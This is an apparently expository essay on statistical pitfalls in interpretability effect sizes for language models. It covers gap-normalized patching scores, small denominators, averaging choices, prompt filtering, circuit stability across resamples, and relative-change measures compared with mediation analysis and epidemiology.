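proportion mediated = ab / (ab + c′)

In *Statistical properties of four effect-size measures for mediation models*, Miočević, O'Rourke and colleagues (2017) tested this ratio on 1,000 simulated datasets for each of 320 combinations of sample size and effect size. For comparison, they also divided the indirect effect by the standard deviation of the outcome, which is close to zero only when the outcome hardly varies.

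As the sample size grew from 10 to 1,000, estimates of this standardized effect became more stable and steadily less biased. The proportion mediated did not improve consistently, and its confidence interval did not reliably narrow. One likely reason is that some of the simulated total effects were zero. When the true total effect is zero, its estimate and standard error shrink together as the sample grows, so the estimate never becomes clearly different from zero.

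A related measure, the indirect effect divided by the direct effect, did even worse. In simulations with two mediators, some of its intervals were more than 2,000 wide. In the model with one mediator, neither ratio was badly biased when the direct effect was at least medium-sized and the sample size was at least 500. Earlier simulations by MacKinnon, Warsi and Dwyer found that studies with a binary cause needed about 500 participants for the proportion mediated and 5,000 for the ratio of indirect to direct effect.

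These warnings have had limited effect. *Mediation analysis methods used in observational research* reviewed published studies and found that more than a third reported the proportion mediated, including 21 with fewer than 500 participants. The review advises against using the measure in small samples.

The first is when the direct and indirect effects have opposite signs. Suppose one route through a network raises the logit difference by 2.0 and another lowers it by 1.6. The total effect is 0.4, so the first route accounts for 500% of it. More data would make this estimate more precise, but it still would not be a proportion. The R package *manymome* therefore computes the proportion only if all the effects have the same sign.

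The total effect can also be too small to matter. A patch could recover 90% of a gap of 0.02 logits, and with enough prompts we could estimate this precisely. But the whole gap would change the odds of the right answer by only 2%, so the patch would have little effect despite the high percentage.

Small total effects make estimates unreliable even with more elaborate methods. *Mendelian randomisation for mediation analysis* covers studies that use genetic differences between people as natural experiments. In its simulations, the estimated proportion of the effect that is mediated was implausible when there was no true total effect, and had a large standard deviation when the total effect was weak or imprecisely estimated.

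### Surrogate endpoints

Clinical trials use almost the same ratio. Waiting for a final outcome such as survival can take years, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint, an earlier measurement such as tumor size that could stand in for it. To judge a surrogate, they estimate the treatment's effect on the final outcome twice, once as usual and once after adjusting for the surrogate. The proportion of treatment effect explained is

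1 − (adjusted effect / unadjusted effect)

In a linear model, this ratio equals the proportion mediated, because the adjusted effect is c′ and the unadjusted effect is ab + c′, so it has the same denominator problem. Miočević and colleagues cite Freedman's work on the ratio for surrogate endpoints as part of the evidence that estimating the proportion mediated requires large samples, large effects or both.

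Suppose the estimated ratio is 75% and researchers want to show that the true value is above 50%. If the numerator and denominator have independent errors of equal size, the lower limit of Fieller's 95% interval reaches 50% only when the total effect is about 8.8 standard errors from zero. If the correlation between the errors is 0.9, about 4.6 standard errors are enough. Both requirements are much stricter than the usual 1.96 standard errors for showing that a treatment has an effect.

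### From patients to prompts

Activation patching fits into this framework quite directly:

| Mediation analysis | Surrogate endpoints | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Treatment | Changing the corrupted prompt to the clean one |
| Mediator | Surrogate endpoint | The patched activation, or the circuit |
| Outcome | Final outcome | The output measure, such as the logit difference |
| Total effect | Unadjusted effect | The gap |
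| Indirect effect | Part explained by the surrogate | The change in output from the patch |
| Direct effect | Adjusted effect | The part of the gap that the patch does not restore |
| Proportion mediated | Proportion explained | Gap-normalized score |

*When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* (2026), which studies how language models compare numbers, describes the numerator of its patching score as an indirect effect.

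The biggest difference from medical trials is that researchers can repeat an intervention on the same network. A patient receives either the treatment or the placebo, so medical researchers estimate the effect by comparing groups. A network can process the clean prompt, the corrupted prompt and the patched version of the same prompt. Repeating any of these runs gives the same result apart from rounding errors. Resampling adds some randomness through the choice of replacement prompts, but researchers can fix that choice.

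The remaining uncertainty comes from the choice of prompts. If researchers only want to describe how a circuit behaves on a particular set of 100 prompts, the numerator and gap are exact and they don't need a confidence interval. But most papers make claims about a task and treat the prompts as examples of it. The standard error of the gap is then the standard deviation of the gap across prompts, divided by the square root of the number of prompts.

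This assumes that the prompts are independent, which template-generated prompts often are not. A thousand sentences from five templates may contain little more information about other sentence structures than five sentences would. For claims beyond those templates, researchers should calculate the standard error from the variation between templates, and five templates are a very small sample.

However, extra prompts are much easier to get than extra patients. Suppose the standard error of 0.15 in the small-gap experiment came from 100 independent prompts. Researchers would need about 5,600 prompts to make the gap 20 standard errors from zero, as in the large-gap experiment. Many clinical trials could not recruit that many patients, but a program can easily write that many sentences for a task like IOI.

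The comparison also fails when effects are not additive. In the linear mediation model, the indirect and direct effects sum to the total, so if 75% is mediated, 25% is left for everything else. In a neural network, components can back each other up or work only in combination. Patching one head could restore 75% of the gap and patching another on its own could restore 60%, so even a precisely measured score is not necessarily a share of a fixed total.

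### Testing the gap before reading the score

Warnings about small gaps are often vague. For example, *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) interprets the gap-normalized score only when its denominator is "positive and not too small", but gives no threshold. *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds* more helpfully reports that its denominators average 10 to 13 logits. But a gap of 10 logits measured on a handful of very different prompts could be less certain than a gap of 0.5 logits measured on thousands of similar ones, so readers also need the standard error.

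According to Franz's guide, the delta method and the ordinary bootstrap are safe for a 95% interval if the denominator's standard error is less than a third of its value. In patching, the denominator is the average gap, so the gap should be more than 3 standard errors above zero. If it is closer to zero, researchers should use Fieller's method or Hwang's bootstrap, which may give an unbounded confidence set.

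A score that passes this test can still be imprecise. With a gap of exactly 3 standard errors and independent errors, Fieller's interval for a score of 75% runs from 9% to 252%, so researchers need to report the interval as well as the test result. If they only want to know whether a circuit recovers more than half of the gap, they can avoid the ratio by calculating n_i − 0.5 d_i for each prompt and testing whether the average is above zero.

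Researchers also should not test many tasks and report only those whose measured gap is significantly above zero. Suppose a task has a true gap of 0.15 with a standard error of 0.15, and a circuit truly recovers 75% of it. The measured gap would be significantly above zero in only about 17% of samples, and in those samples it would be at least 0.29, nearly twice its true value. If the errors in the gap and in the recovered effect are independent, the scores from these samples would average less than 38%. Franz notes that if researchers report only ratios with finite confidence intervals, the true confidence level can be arbitrarily low.

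Papers should therefore report the gap and its standard error next to every normalized score. When the gap is not clearly above zero, the numerator and the gap in their original units are more informative than their ratio. Readers can tell that the experiment needs more prompts if they see "the patch raised the logit difference by 0.15 ± 0.15, and the gap was 0.20 ± 0.15", but not if they see only "the patch recovered 75%".

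## Averaging over prompts and leaving prompts out

A published score usually summarizes hundreds of prompts. Researchers can average the recovered effects and the gaps over all prompts and then divide the first average by the second, which gives a ratio of means. They can also divide the effect by the gap for each prompt and average the results, which gives a mean of ratios. The two can differ greatly on the same data, and researchers who use the mean of ratios are often tempted to drop the prompts that cause problems.

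### How the two averages are related

For prompt i, let n_i be the recovered effect, d_i the gap, and r_i = n_i / d_i the prompt's own score. Let N, D and R be the averages of n_i, d_i and r_i. Since n_i = r_i d_i, N is the average of a product, which equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

N = R D + Cov(r, d)

Dividing by D gives

N / D = R + Cov(r, d) / D

The ratio of means therefore equals the mean of ratios plus the covariance of score and gap, divided by the mean gap. They agree if every prompt has the same gap, or if a prompt's gap is uncorrelated with its score. The ratio of means is also a weighted average of the prompts' scores, with the gaps as weights:

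N / D = Σ d_i r_i / Σ d_i

An invented set of three prompts shows how much this matters:

| Gap | Recovered effect | Prompt's own score | Weight in the ratio of means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 3.6 | 90% | 56.3% |
| 3.0 | 2.4 | 80% | 42.3% |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 900% | 1.4% |

The ratio of means is 6.9 / 7.1, or 97%, and the mean of ratios is 357%. The covariance term accounts for the difference of about 259 percentage points. Without the prompt whose gap is 0.1, the two averages are 86% and 85%.

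The ratio of means is the more sensible summary here, but 97% still overstates how accurate the circuit is. The circuit falls short by 0.4 and 0.6 on two prompts and overshoots by 0.8 on the other, so the errors nearly cancel. Their absolute sizes add up to 1.8, which is 25% of the total gap.

The ratio of means can also be less stable than the mean of the individual scores. Suppose the gap is 1.0 on one prompt and −0.9 on another, and the circuit recovers 1.0 and −0.5. The individual scores are 100% and 56%, with a mean of 78%, but the ratio of means is 0.5 / 0.1, or 500%. The gaps nearly cancel, so the two prompts get weights of 10 and −9.

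Dividing by each prompt's own gap can also reverse the ranking of two circuits, even if all scores lie between 0% and 100%. Suppose two prompts have gaps of 4.0 and 0.5:

| | Recovered on the large-gap prompt | Recovered on the small-gap prompt | Ratio of means | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit A | 3.6 (90%) | 0.10 (20%) | 82% | 55% |
| Circuit B | 2.8 (70%) | 0.45 (90%) | 72% | 80% |

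Circuit A recovers more of the total effect, while circuit B recovers a larger share on the average prompt. Either can be reasonable to measure. But the mean of ratios gives a prompt with a gap of 0.5 the same weight as one with a gap of 4.0, and when some gaps are close to zero, dividing by them gives it heavy tails.

### The IOI circuit, prompt by prompt

In 2022, Wang and colleagues calculated their 87% as a ratio of means. In 2024, Miller and colleagues ablated the heads outside the same circuit in a similar way and calculated both the ratio of means and the mean of ratios. The mean of ratios was substantially higher.

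Given the identity, this implies that the circuit tends to score higher on prompts where the full model only weakly prefers the right name, because the divisor here is the full model's logit difference. A few extreme prompts would be enough to produce this pattern, and Miller and colleagues found several with scores in the tens of thousands of percent.

A circuit can get such scores without behaving strangely. If the full model's logit difference is 0.01 on some prompt and the circuit's is 2.0, the score is 20,000%. In a set of 1,000 prompts, this one prompt would add 20 percentage points to the mean of ratios, but less than 0.06 points to the ratio of means if the full model's average is 3.56, as in the original study. GPT-2 small assigns a higher logit to the wrong name on 0.7% of IOI prompts, so it is unsurprising that its logit difference is close to zero on a few others.

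The score also depends on the order of the names. Researchers call a prompt ABBA if the correct name comes first ("When Mary and John went to the store, John gave") and BABA if it comes second ("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave"). The circuit scored consistently higher on BABA prompts, so a different mix of the two formats would change the overall score even if the circuit stayed the same.

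Even without the outliers, the scores varied widely, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half of the scores) of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues concluded that the circuit reproduces the model's behavior on average but not on many individual prompts. They suspect that a circuit with such varied scores has been partly optimized to balance very high scores against very low ones. They recommend reporting the worst case as well as the average.

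### Are the extreme scores a fault of the circuit?

*Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* argues that the extreme scores are mostly harmless. The paper searched for a separate circuit for each prompt, always with about the same number of edges, to rule out the possibility that the extreme scores arise because a single circuit for all prompts might suit some better than others. The scores still varied greatly. On one group of verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small, most circuits had low errors, but one missed the target of 100% by about 2,000 percentage points.

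The paper then compared each prompt's gap with two measures of error. The relative error, |1 − score|, was largest on prompts with small gaps. The raw error, before dividing by the gap, tended to be smaller on those prompts. Circuits with the worst scores were therefore often closer to the full model than circuits with good scores. These trends held up well across IOI, Greater-Than and verb agreement, in GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M.

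Division by a small number is part of the explanation, but the paper also describes a property of the network it calls selective contribution scaling. When the gap is larger, the most important edges contribute much more, while the many minor edges contribute about the same. Suppose that on a prompt with a gap of 4.0, the important edges contribute 3.7 and the minor ones 0.3, and that on a prompt with a gap of 0.5, they contribute 0.3 and 0.2. A circuit that keeps only the important edges scores 92.5% on the first prompt and 60% on the second, although its raw error is larger on the first.

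Single-prompt scores also vary erratically with circuit size. For the prompt with the extreme score, a circuit of 31 edges missed the target by 27 percentage points, but some larger circuits missed it by about 8,000. To reduce this noise, the paper assigns each circuit the worst error found at its own size or any larger size. It also argues that an overall score should penalize errors less on prompts with small gaps. The ratio of means already does this, because it weights each prompt by its gap.

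This convincingly explains the most extreme scores and makes a 20,000% score on one IOI prompt much less alarming. It does not explain the interquartile range, because a few prompts with tiny gaps hardly affect the middle half of the data. If the full model's logit difference is 3.0 on two prompts and the circuit scores 60% on one and 110% on the other, the circuit really does behave differently on them. Plotting raw error against the gap would help readers distinguish such differences from extreme scores caused by tiny gaps.

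### Filters change which prompts the score describes

The most common fix is to drop prompts with small gaps. Chlon and colleagues did this when they patched Qwen2.5-7B on random sequences of zeros and ones. They generated 256 pairs of prompts and kept 229, but did not report the threshold. In the dropped pairs, the clean and corrupted sequences lead to nearly the same prediction, so the published scores cover only pairs with larger differences in prediction.

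Dropping 27 of the 256 pairs could noticeably change the score. If the published 88.7% is the average of the remaining pairs' scores, and the dropped pairs had averaged 0%, the score for all 256 would be 79%. If the dropped pairs had averaged 300%, it would be 111%. Both values lie outside the published interval of 83.8% to 93.9%, because that interval accounts only for the uncertainty from sampling pairs that passed the filter.

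A very low threshold avoids this problem but does little to prevent inflated effects. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) excludes a prompt only if the model's clean logit difference is within 0.000001 of zero, which removes almost no prompts. A prompt with a difference of 0.001 would be kept, and dividing by that difference would inflate an effect a thousandfold. The paper also requires the model's final answer to be correct. This condition probably matters more, and it limits the results to problems the model can solve.

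Datta and colleagues combine both kinds of filter in their study of letter counting. They keep a pair of prompts only if the gap is above 0.5 and the clean logit difference is positive. They want to explain why the models they study are right only about a third of the time, roughly the rate expected from guessing. Yet the filter removes the prompts on which the model most strongly favors wrong counts. Some failures remain, because the logit difference compares the correct answer with the average of two wrong ones, and one of those can still have a higher logit than the correct answer. The patching results are therefore better evidence about near misses than about the worst failures.

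Hanna and colleagues filter prompts by the model's performance rather than by the gap. For Hypernymy, the task of naming a category, they exclude every prompt on which GPT-2 small's probability difference is below 0.1, which leaves 198 prompts. This filter ensures that there is some behavior to explain, so their score describes categories that GPT-2 small can name. They don't need the filter to prevent extreme ratios, because they average before dividing.

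Selecting prompts by the full model's output can also bias the score, because that output depends partly on components outside the circuit. Suppose a circuit has a logit difference of 2.0 on every prompt and the lower reference is zero. The rest of the model raises the logit difference to 3.0 on half of the prompts and lowers it to 0.2 on the other half. Over all prompts, the circuit averages 2.0 and the full model 1.6, so the score is 125%. If researchers drop prompts on which the full model is below 0.5, they remove all the prompts on which the other components lower the logit difference, and the score falls to 67%.

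The same choice arises at every token in studies of longer texts. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (Cheng, Wiegreffe and Manocha, 2026) compares two versions of a model and averages faithfulness only over positions where the two would choose different next tokens. At the other positions the logit difference is zero by definition, so computing faithfulness would mean dividing by zero. But leaving these positions out means that a circuit that wrongly changed the output at one of them would not get a lower score.

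Instead of dropping prompts, researchers can give them unequal weights. When Datta and colleagues combine a component's scores across templates and token positions, they weight each score by its own absolute size:

Σ |s_i| s_i / Σ |s_i|

Weighting scores by their size prevents many scores near zero from hiding a few strong effects. If a component scores 50% in one place and 0% in nine others, the ordinary average is 5%, but the weighted average is 50%. The weighted average describes the component's effect where it has one, which is useful for finding components but overstates their overall importance.

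Applied to the three-prompt example, this weighting gives 771%, which is higher than the ordinary mean of ratios. It gives more weight to large scores, which are often large because the gap is small. Weighting by the gap has the opposite effect. Requiring the gap to exceed 0.5 would remove the small-gap prompt and lower the result from 771% to 85%, so the first weighting depends heavily on the filter.

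A ratio of means over all prompts does not require leaving any prompts out, as long as the mean gap is clearly above zero. If researchers want to describe a typical prompt, the median of the prompts' scores is safer than their mean. In the three-prompt example, the median is 90%. If researchers do filter prompts, they should report the threshold, the number of prompts removed, and the ratio of means with and without those prompts.

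### Averages over different kinds of prompts

An average can also mislead when no gap is small, because a model may process different prompts in different ways. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* looked for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 verb-agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence template, with many shared edges within each group and almost none between them. The paper concludes that a complete circuit for a task may be impossible to find, since people can phrase the same task in countless ways.

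A high score does not reveal such a mixture. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, combined two unrelated tasks on purpose. One was addition. The other was entity binding, in which the model reads which object is in which box and then has to name the contents of one box. They searched Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct for circuits with 5% of its edges:

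| Prompts used to find the circuit | Score on addition | Score on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 92% | −17% |
| Entity binding only | 12% | 60% |
| Half of each | 92% | 70% |

The circuit from the mixed prompts does well on both tasks, but neither single-task circuit works on the other task. Nearly all of the mixed circuit's edges came from one or both of the single-task circuits, so it seems to combine two mechanisms rather than capture one that the tasks share.

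The same can happen within a task. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, Rai and colleagues found a circuit using prompts that ask about the first of eight objects. It scored 93% on new prompts of that kind but 27% when the question was about the eighth object. On a test set with equal numbers of both types and equal gaps, the circuit would score 60%, which is 33 points away from its score on either type. If the gaps were three times as large for questions about the first object, the ratio of means would be 76.5%. Separate scores for each template or type of question would show the difference.

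### How much a score moves when the prompts change

Rai and colleagues also measured how much a fixed circuit's score depends on the choice of test prompts. They drew two bootstrap samples from a test set of 200 prompts, recorded the difference between the circuit's two scores, and repeated this 2,000 times. The "noise floor" is the 95th percentile of these differences. Its median across 49 combinations of model and prompt type was 5.6 percentage points.

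A noise floor compares two noisy scores, so it is wider than the margin of error of one score. If the scores are approximately normal, we can divide by the square root of 2 to get the usual 95% margin:

| Task | Noise floor (percentage points) | Approximate margin for one score |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 1.3 to 3.1 | ±0.9 to ±2.2 |
| Sequence completion | 2.8 to 7.5 | ±2.0 to ±5.3 |
| IOI | 3.0 to 9.6 | ±2.1 to ±6.8 |
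| Entity binding | 5.5 to 21.9 | ±3.9 to ±15.5 |

In the median case, a score of 85% would have a margin of about 4 points either way. For the noisiest entity-binding prompts, the range would be about 70% to 100%. Using four times as many independent prompts would halve these margins.

Another type of prompt, which identified boxes by color, had a noise floor of about 122 points. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct answered only 57% of these prompts correctly with two objects to choose from, and the gap in average logit difference between the full model and the empty circuit was close to zero. The circuit built for these prompts scored 57% on them, while a circuit built for prompts with lettered boxes scored 249%. Rai and colleagues excluded this comparison and explained why, which is more informative than publishing either score.

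They used the noise floors to test whether circuits transfer between versions of a task. A circuit failed only if it scored below the circuit built for those prompts by more than the noise floor. Of 136 pairs of versions, 43 transferred in both directions, 86 in one direction and 7 in neither. The test is probably cautious about declaring failures, because both circuits run on the same prompts and some of the sampling error cancels when one score is subtracted from the other.

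These noise floors cover only the test prompts. Finding the circuit with a different set of prompts might produce a different circuit, and Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026) measured how different in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*. They first calculated the exact effects of single edges in GPT-2 small by patching. The standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half its mean. When they estimated the effects with edge attribution patching, the faster gradient method, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

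Averaging over many prompts can still give a precise estimate. If the standard deviation across prompts is half the mean, averaging over 100 independent prompts reduces the standard error to 5% of the mean. But circuit searches keep or drop each edge by comparing its average effect to a cutoff, so a small error can change the decision for an edge near the cutoff.

Méloux and colleagues repeated the whole search on altered data, in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. They compared circuits by the Jaccard index, the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one. Circuit error is the share of prompts on which the circuit's output differs from the full model's.

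| Change to the prompts | Mean Jaccard index | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampling the original prompts with replacement | 0.561 | 44% |
| Generating new datasets | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrasing the prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

If two circuits have 100 edges each, an index of 0.561 means they share about 72, and an index of 0.79 means they share about 88. Oddly, resampling the same prompts changes the circuits more than writing new ones. This may be partly because a resampled set contains only about 63% of the original prompts, with many repeated, so it carries less information than a new set of the same size. The rows also cover different tasks, because the researchers did not paraphrase the verb-agreement prompts. Circuit error on that task was about 75% in one of the Llama models, so leaving it out probably lowers the average.

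Better estimates of each edge's effect can help. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* proposes a method called CEAP, which follows how each activation changes between the corrupted and the clean prompt instead of assuming a constant rate of change. The circuits CEAP found from different samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped with one another at least as much as those from EAP-IG, the method of Hanna and colleagues, and were about as faithful.

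The choice of corruption also matters. Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The circuits changed with the strength of the noise, and their overlap varied most at around 0.2. Weak and strong noise effectively test different things, since some components may respond only to large changes in the input.

They recommend that researchers repeat the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and report the average overlap and the variation in circuit error. They tentatively suggest requiring a mean Jaccard index of at least 0.8 to call a circuit stable.

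This check is needed even when the score is steady. On Greater-Than in the instruction-tuned Llama model, one combination of settings produced a circuit with 28 edges and another produced one with 10. The two circuits shared only about three edges, yet their circuit errors were 19% and 20%.

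## Effects reported as a relative change

A relative change uses one reference value, the output before the intervention, while a gap-normalized score uses two. A probability that rises from 0.3 to 0.6 has a relative change of 100%, and so does one that rises from 0.0003 to 0.0006.

### Ratios of two probabilities

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, studied gender bias in GPT-2. For a prompt such as "The nurse said that", they divide the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype by the probability of the one that fits it:

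y = p(he) / p(she)

They then replace "nurse" with "man" and calculate the total effect:

total effect = (y_man − y_nurse) / y_nurse = y_man / y_nurse − 1

In their worked example, "he" and "she" have probabilities of 3.1% and 22.4% after "nurse", and 31.5% and 2.4% after "man". The ratio of "he" to "she" rises from 0.138 to 13.1, so the total effect is 93.8, or 9,380%. The paper prints 92.6 because it rounds the first ratio to 0.14. To get a neuron's indirect effect, the researchers patch its value from the "man" prompt into the "nurse" prompt and use the same formula.

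Because y is e raised to the power of the logit difference, an intervention that changes the logit difference by Δ scores e^Δ − 1, regardless of the starting point. A neuron that adds 1.0 to the logit difference scores 172%, and one that adds 4.0 scores 5,360%.

When researchers average relative changes over prompts, the result depends mostly on the prompts with the largest shifts. If an intervention adds 1.0 to log y on one prompt and 7.0 on another, the mean relative change is about 549. Adding 4.0 on both prompts, which is the same average shift, gives about 54. Vig and colleagues chose a proportional change because y varies so much between prompts. After "man", for example, "he" is between 3 and 55 times as probable as "she", depending on the sentence template. Dividing by each prompt's starting ratio removes these differences in starting point, but it doesn't reduce the weight of large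 shifts in the average.

On sentences about professions, the average total effect ranged from 97 to 225 across five sizes of GPT-2, against 0.12 for an untrained model. On Winobias, a dataset that tests which person a pronoun refers to, it ranged from 0.12 to 1.05. Vig and colleagues concluded that larger models are more sensitive to gender bias, and checked this with other measures:

| Model | Relative change in y | Change in normalized probability difference |
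|---|---|---|
| DistilGPT-2 | 0.118 | 0.045 |
| GPT-2 small | 0.249 | 0.079 |
| GPT-2 medium | 0.774 | 0.164 |
| GPT-2 large | 0.751 | 0.166 |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.049 | 0.205 |

The general trend is the same in both columns, but the largest model's effect is 8.9 times the smallest model's in the first and 4.6 times in the second. The paper also reports total variation distance, which is only 27% higher for the largest model than for the smallest. These distances are puzzling because, with two normalized probabilities, the distance should be half the absolute change in their difference, yet the published values are much larger than the changes in the table.

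Reporting effects as relative changes can also make neurons look synergistic when their effects on the logit difference only add up. Two neurons that each double y have an effect of 100% each, but together they quadruple y, which is an effect of 300%. This affects the interpretation of a result from Vig and colleagues, who describe the neurons in GPT-2 small as synergistic. The separate effects of all neurons sum to 4.0, while changing all of them at once has an effect of 112.3.

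On a single prompt, combining separate scores that sum to S in this way gives at most e^S − 1. For DistilGPT-2, S is 6.8 and the limit is about 900, so the observed joint effect of 130.9 does not require synergy. For GPT-2 large, S is 2.1 and the limit is 7.2, far below the observed 96.9. The GPT-2 large result is better evidence of synergy, although an average over many prompts can exceed the limit without it.

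### Subject and verb agreement

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, used the same formula for verb agreement. Their y is the probability of the wrong verb form divided by the probability of the right one. The intervention changes the subject from singular to plural or the reverse, which makes the wrong form right. The total effect is therefore

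total effect = 1 / (y_singular × y_plural) − 1

The effect is the product of the model's preferences for the correct verb form with each subject, minus 1. When the verb directly followed the subject, the average effect was between 1,000 and 5,000, depending on the model. Finlayson and colleagues contrast these values with effects below 250 for gender bias.

Much of the range from 1,000 to 5,000 reflects small differences between very confident models. If a model prefers the right form equally strongly for both subjects, an effect of 1,000 corresponds to odds of about 32 to 1, and an effect of 5,000 to about 71 to 1. If we consider only the two verb forms, the effect becomes five times as large when the probability of the right one rises by 1.7 percentage points, from 96.9% to 98.6%.

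Finlayson and colleagues expected larger models to have larger effects, because larger models choose the right form more often, but they found no such pattern. Accuracy can rise without a rise in the average total effect, because accuracy depends on how often the right form is more probable, whereas the average depends heavily on the prompts where the right form is overwhelmingly more probable.

They also found larger effects when adverbs separated the subject from the verb. They suggest this happens because adverbs make both verb forms more probable, but the right one more so. They support this with a log-scale plot, and caution that increases that look similar on it are much larger in absolute terms for the more probable form. But equal increases on a log scale don't change y, the ratio of the wrong form's probability to the right form's. If the right form rises from 0.01 to 0.02 and the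 wrong one from 0.0001 to 0.0002, the right form gains 100 times as much probability, but y stays at 0.01. The larger total effects must therefore come from the two log probabilities increasing by different amounts.

### Arithmetic

Stolfo, Belinkov and Sachan (2023), in *A Mechanistic Interpretation of Arithmetic Reasoning in Language Models*, measured the change in each answer's own probability. They took two questions with different numbers, whose answers are r and r′. They ran the model on the question with answer r′ and patched in one component's activation from the question with answer r. If P is a probability before the patch and P* after it, the score is

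½ [ (P*(r) − P(r)) / P(r) + (P(r′) − P*(r′)) / P*(r′) ]

The term for r divides by the unpatched probability, while the term for r′ divides by the patched one, so both terms can grow without limit. If both terms divided by the unpatched probability, the r′ term could not exceed 1, because a probability cannot fall by more than 100%.

Suppose a patch lowers the probability of r′ from 0.8 to 0.4 and raises that of r from 0.001 to 0.1. The terms for r and r′ are 99 and 1, so the score, their average, is 50. If r had risen from 0.1 to 0.4 instead, it would have gained about three times as much probability, but the score would be only 2. A model that assigns high probability to r′ before the patch leaves little for r, so its scores tend to be higher.

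Stolfo and colleagues found that effects in GPT-J differed in size between the four arithmetic operations, and linked this to the model's accuracy on each (for example, 82.8% on multiplication and 40.8% on division). They repeated the main analysis with differences in log-probability, which do not have a small denominator, and identified the same parts of the network. Patching the MLPs in layers 19 and 20 also corrected the most wrong answers. The evidence for where the model calculates its answer is therefore stronger than the evidence for how much each part contributes.

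One comparison deserves more caution. To find components that encode the result rather than the numbers in the question, they used pairs of questions with the same answer, such as 25 + 7 and 14 + 18. With r = r′, and x as the patched probability divided by the unpatched one, the formula becomes

½ (x + 1/x) − 1

When the two answers are the same, the score is never negative, and small changes in probability give scores close to zero. A change by a factor of 1.1 gives only 0.0045. If the answers differ and both probabilities change by that factor in the expected direction, the score is 0.1. For a factor of 2, the scores are 0.25 when the answers are the same and 1 when they differ.

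The late MLPs' share of the total MLP effect at all positions, calculated by summing log(1 + score), fell from 40.2% when the answers differed to 4.4% when they were the same. Stolfo and colleagues take the drop as evidence that these MLPs encode the result. Part of the drop could come from the formula, which shrinks small effects more than large ones. Their log-probability measure uses the absolute change when the answers are the same, so recalculating both shares with it would be a good test of this possibility.

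### The share of the remaining room

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, divided by the distance from the starting probability to 1. They edited GPT-J's weights to make it complete a sentence with a new, false fact, and scored each edit as

(p* − p) / (1 − p)

where p is the probability of the new answer before the edit and p* its probability after. A score of 100% means that the new answer has a probability of 1. The editing method ROME scored 99% on average at layer 6.

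A false answer usually starts with a probability near zero, so the score is close to p*. But Hase and colleagues also used the score for edits that raise the probability of correct answers the model already gives. An increase from 0.98 to 0.99 then scores 50%, the same as an increase from 0 to 0.5. The score therefore exaggerates effects on answers that are already very probable, unlike a relative change, which exaggerates effects on improbable ones.

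For edits meant to erase a fact, they kept only the 489 of 652 facts with a probability of at least 0.02, so that there was a reasonable amount of probability to remove. In another experiment, they set activations to zero and reported the share of the original probability that this removed. That share cannot exceed 100%, so it avoids the extreme values that a relative increase can take. Their main conclusion, that causal tracing (a form of patching) does not show which layer is best to edit, also held with unscaled measures.

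### How the scores rank two components

Suppose a target answer has a probability of 0.0001 on one prompt and 0.3 on another. Patching component A raises the first probability to 0.001 and leaves the second unchanged. Patching component B raises the second to 0.6 and leaves the first unchanged.

| Effect on the prompt that changes | Component A (0.0001 to 0.001) | Component B (0.3 to 0.6) | Larger effect |
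|---|---|---|---|
| Relative change | +900% | +100% | A |
| Absolute change | +0.0009 | +0.3 | B |
| Share of the remaining room | 0.09% | 43% | B |
| Change in log-probability | 2.30 | 0.69 | A |
| Change in log odds | 2.30 | 1.25 | A |

Averaging over both prompts halves all these effects without changing their order. Component A's relative effect is nine times as large as B's, but B's absolute effect is 333 times as large as A's. The five measures can rank components differently only when researchers combine or compare prompts with different starting probabilities.

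### Relative risk, odds ratios and risk differences

Epidemiologists have debated the same choice between relative and absolute effects for decades. If a drug lowers the risk of a heart attack from 2% to 1%, the relative risk is 0.5 and the risk difference is 1 percentage point. Doctors would have to treat 100 people to prevent one heart attack. If the drug lowers the risk from 20% to 10%, the relative risk is still 0.5, but treating 10 people is enough.

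The odds ratio compares p / (1 − p) with and without treatment. For rare outcomes, it is close to the relative risk. In a network that chooses between two answers, its logarithm is the change in the logit difference, so a patch that always adds 2.0 has a constant odds ratio of 7.4. Its effect looks very uneven on the other scales:

| Probability before | Probability after | Absolute change (percentage points) | Relative change | Share of remaining room |
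|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.007 | 0.6 | +634% | 0.6% |
| 0.3 | 0.760 | 46.0 | +153% | 66% |
| 0.9 | 0.985 | 8.5 | +9.5% | 85% |

A researcher who used only relative changes might conclude that the component matters mainly for improbable answers, while one who used only absolute changes might conclude that it matters mainly when the model is undecided. Whether an effect varies between prompts, or two components interact, therefore depends on the scale. The choice of scale matters less for small effects, which can seem additive on either one. For example, two increases of 12% give 24% if they add and 25.4% if they multiply. This may explain why Vig and colleagues found, to their surprise, that the direct and indirect effects of attention heads added up to roughly the total effect in a nonlinear model.

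The main argument for relative risks is that they often vary less between populations than risk differences do, which makes it easier to apply a trial's result to other patients. But a relative risk cannot stay constant at every baseline, since a risk of 40% cannot triple. A relative change also depends on which outcome researchers count. When a patch lowers the probability of the model's original answer from 0.9 to 0.8, that probability falls by 11%, while the combined probability of all other answers rises by 100%, from 0.1 to 0.2.

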